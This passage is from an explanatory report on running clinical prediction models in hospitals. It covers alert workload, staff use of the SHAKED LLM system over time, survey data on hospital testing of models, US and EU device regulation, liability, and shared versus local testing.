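A ward can estimate how much work a model's alerts will create before it switches the model on. An invented ward with 40 patients has 1,200 patient-days in a 30-day month, and a patient deteriorates on 24 of them. The model flags 120 patient-days (10%) and catches 18 of the 24 cases, so its positive predictive value is 15%. If a nurse needs 10 minutes to check each flagged patient, the ward spends 20 hours a month on alerts, or about 67 minutes for each case the model catches.

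Each useful alert takes more staff time if staff already know about some of these patients. If they were already worried about 12 of the 18, staff spend 20 hours finding the other six, or more than three hours for each. That may still be a good use of time if an early response often prevents a transfer to intensive care.

The table compares ways to organise the same work.

| Arrangement | Interruptions on the ward | Ward staff time | Central nurse's time | True cases found |
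|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three alerts a day per flagged patient | 360 | 60 hours | None | 18 |
| Repeat alerts muted | 120 | 20 hours | None | 18 |
| Higher threshold | 48 | 8 hours | None | 12 |
| Two tiers of alert | 48 | 10.4 hours | None | 15 |
| Central nurse reviews first | 40 | 6.7 hours | 10 hours | 16 |

**Muting** removes repeated work. In this example it misses no true cases, because the nurse recognises each one at the first alert. In practice, muting lowered the measured accuracy of the Epic model in Boston, and a patient may get worse while alerts are muted. COMPOSER mutes alerts for eight hours if the nurse suspects no infection and for 12 hours after the other two answers, so a nurse who wrongly rules out an infection could miss a useful second warning.

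Sepsis Watch originally had a 12-hour "snooze" that removed a patient from the screen. The second version had no snooze and kept every patient visible on one of four lists. A hospital can therefore stop an alert from interrupting people without hiding the patient.

**Tiered alerts** interrupt staff only for the highest scores and put the rest on a list to review at a quieter time. In the table, the 48 highest-risk alerts include 12 true cases. A nurse spends two minutes on each of the other 72 and recognises three of the six true cases among them. This finds three more cases than raising the threshold alone, and takes 2.4 more hours of work. But patients on the list wait longer, so tiers suit problems that develop over a day better than those that develop in an hour.

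**A central review nurse** checks the alerts from several wards and passes on only those that seem to need a response. In the table, this nurse spends five minutes on each of the 120 alerts and passes on 40, including 16 of the 18 true cases. Ward staff save 13 hours, but the nurse's reviews take 10, so the hospital saves only about three. The nurse also gets better at judging alerts with practice, but has to judge them without seeing the patient.

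At 10 hours per ward, it would take 72 such wards to fill a post staffed day and night. Most hospitals would therefore have to combine the role with other duties, as Duke did. Duke's team agreed on a maximum of four high-risk alerts an hour for one nurse. On an average day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and another 7 were at high risk, or less than one patient an hour in total. But patients don't arrive evenly, and the nurse may be at an emergency elsewhere in the hospital.

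### Use over time

Staff may stop using a tool even if its advice is good. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a system that combines several large language models, in a busy emergency department. The trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the system. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

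The odds that a doctor would open the system fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. If a doctor had a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift and the odds kept falling at that rate, the chance would be about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil attributes this to fatigue, which is plausible but hard to separate from other changes during a shift. Later in a shift, a doctor may have more patients or may be finishing cases instead of starting new ones. Fatigue within a shift also wouldn't explain why use fell from week to week. Some doctors may have been curious at first, then decided the system wasn't worth the time. Doctors used it more for radiology consultations, so they seem to have kept it for cases where they expected it to help.

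Users paid attention to COMPOSER for longer. Nurses closed only about 5.9% of alerts without answering, and their responses stayed consistent over five months. One likely reason is that each nurse got an average of only 1.65 alerts a month. The alert also appeared automatically, whereas doctors had to open SHAKED. However, a nurse can answer an alert without acting on it, and five months is still a short time. A hospital can record use by week and by hour of the shift, and ask staff what has changed when use falls.

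### How many hospitals use and test models

Predictive models are common in American hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. Its table gives the share using predictive AI as 69%, but its text gives 66%, which is also the share that used both predictive and generative AI. In the 2024 survey, 71% had predictive AI in their electronic records, but the questions changed, so the lower 2025 figures do not mean that use fell.

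*Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review that found only 56 prognostic models described in the literature as being in use. The number is probably this low because many hospitals run the same few commercial products and rarely publish anything about them. In 2025, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI had models from the company that supplied their electronic health record.

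Estimates of how many hospitals test their models differ mainly because they define testing differently. Healthcare Dive reports that Nong and colleagues, using the 2023 survey, found that 61% of hospitals with models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. ONC, the US government's health technology office, gives 80% and 73% for the same year, but its figures include hospitals that had tested only some or a few of their models. Counting only those that had tested all or most gives 63% and 44%, almost the same as Nong and colleagues found. By 2024, the share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models had risen to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias.

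Independent hospitals use and test models less than hospitals in larger systems do. The testing figures below are shares of hospitals with models, and they appear to count only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models.

| In 2024 | Independent hospitals | Hospitals in a system |
|---|---|---|
| Use predictive AI in the record | 37% | 86% |
| Tested it for accuracy | 41% | 76% |
| Tested it for bias | 31% | 62% |
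| Evaluated or monitored it after introduction | 38% | 62% |

These figures imply that about 22% of independent hospitals and 21% of hospitals in a system use models but did not report testing most of them for accuracy. The two shares are similar because independent hospitals that use models are much less likely to report this testing, but a smaller share of independent hospitals use models.

The gap in testing may also be smaller than it looks. The survey question covered tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes even if its system had tested the model only at a large teaching hospital. The survey also cannot show how good the tests were.

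Nong and colleagues found more local testing in hospitals with high operating margins and in those that had built their own models. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, they suggest that some hospitals skip testing because of its cost, or because they lack the technical staff, underestimate the possible harm, or think nobody requires it.

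### When US law treats software as a medical device

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. Software that remains a device generally comes under FDA regulation, although the agency does not enforce its requirements for every low-risk product. To be excluded, software for clinicians must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a device such as an ECG machine.
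- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

The first condition matters most for deep learning. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images. A network that analyses chest X-rays is therefore a device, however well its output can be explained. A network that uses only the patient's record might qualify.

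The FDA has interpreted the fourth condition as requiring information such as the software's purpose, its inputs, a plain-language account of its method and the data behind it, validation results, and any missing data for the patient. The condition does not require a clinician to follow every calculation. A list of influential inputs may help but would not be enough by itself. The clinician also needs time to use the information, which is hard to find when an alert requires a response within minutes.

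The FDA issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in January. One change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term the agency does not define. The software must still meet the other conditions.

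Whether software counts as a regulated device also depends on how urgent its prediction is. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, software that estimates future cardiovascular risk from established data, such as blood pressure and smoking history, can qualify for the exclusion, but it would be a regulated device if it predicted an imminent event. By the same reasoning, a model that predicts sepsis in the next four hours is probably a device. Duke's team worked with regulatory officials before its 2018 launch to make sure that Sepsis Watch counted as decision support rather than a diagnostic device, but a hospital could not assume the same classification under today's guidance.

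### Updates, transparency and European law

A manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorisation before it makes a significant change to a device. Under a 2022 law, it can instead ask the FDA to approve a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. It can then make those changes without a new application each time. The San Diego team's similar plan for COMPOSER requires retraining if performance falls below set limits. A local silent trial is still useful, because an approved plan does not show that the new version works at a particular hospital.

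A separate US rule, issued in 2024, required companies with certified electronic health record systems to give users information about the predictive models they supply, such as the training data and test results. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded an executive order on AI from the previous administration, but that did not by itself repeal the rule. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping this requirement. Hospitals can protect themselves by asking for the same information in their contracts.

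In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device, and most such software needs a certificate from an independent body. Many devices certified under the older rules can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class. The 2024 AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need such a certificate. Hospitals, for example, must keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. These duties were originally due to begin on August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028, and a month later it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements.

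### Who is responsible when a vendor's model fails

Suppose a hospital buys a model that worked well elsewhere, but at this hospital the model misses half the cases it should catch. The vendor may be at fault if it exaggerated the evidence or supplied a faulty update. The hospital may be at fault if it chose an unsuitable threshold or ignored signs of a problem. A clinician may be at fault if they followed advice that was plainly wrong. A court would divide the blame based on the facts, the contract and local law.

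Each duty should go to whoever can find and fix the problem. The contract can require the vendor to tell the hospital when it changes the model, and the hospital to tell the vendor when its laboratory changes a test kit. It should also specify who tunes the model, a point of dispute over Epic's model in Michigan. Some duties remain with the hospital regardless of the contract. For instance, a 2024 federal rule required American hospitals to make reasonable efforts from May 2025 to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from decision support tools.

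Deng and colleagues argue that hospitals must make clear who is responsible for monitoring a model and decide in advance how to respond if it gets worse. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals with models said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating them. Several reviewers may catch more problems, but each may also assume that another is checking. A hospital can avoid this by naming one person with the authority to switch the model off.

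### Shared or local testing

Asking every hospital to test every model would duplicate a great deal of work, and small hospitals often lack the staff. A shared service could write the test programs once and employ the statisticians. If a full test took 200 hours, 50 hospitals working separately would need 10,000 hours. If the service could do 150 of the 200 hours of work once for all the hospitals, the total would fall to 2,650 hours. By combining results from many hospitals, the service could also find failures in small groups of patients that no hospital could detect alone.

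Hospitals in the same system can already share staff and tools in this way, which may be one reason they test more often. But they also tend to have more money, so the survey cannot show how much the sharing helps.

A central laboratory cannot reproduce a hospital's data feeds, equipment and routines. It would probably have missed the file format that made the Toronto kidney network flag every kidney. It also could not have chosen one threshold for Epic's model that suited both Michigan and Emory.

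Differences between hospitals can affect a model's performance even within one organisation. Selder and colleagues trained the Amsterdam model on patients from one of the organisation's two hospitals and tested it at the other, then compared this with training on patients from both. With the combined training data, the AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.748 at one hospital and from 0.737 to 0.786 at the other. The combined training sets were also larger, so local data may not explain the whole improvement.

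The most practical arrangement is probably for hospitals to share methods and specialists but run the final test on their own live data. A small hospital may still have too few cases to measure accuracy precisely, but within a few weeks it could find out whether the data reach the model, whether the number of alerts is close to what it expected, and whether staff have time to answer them.
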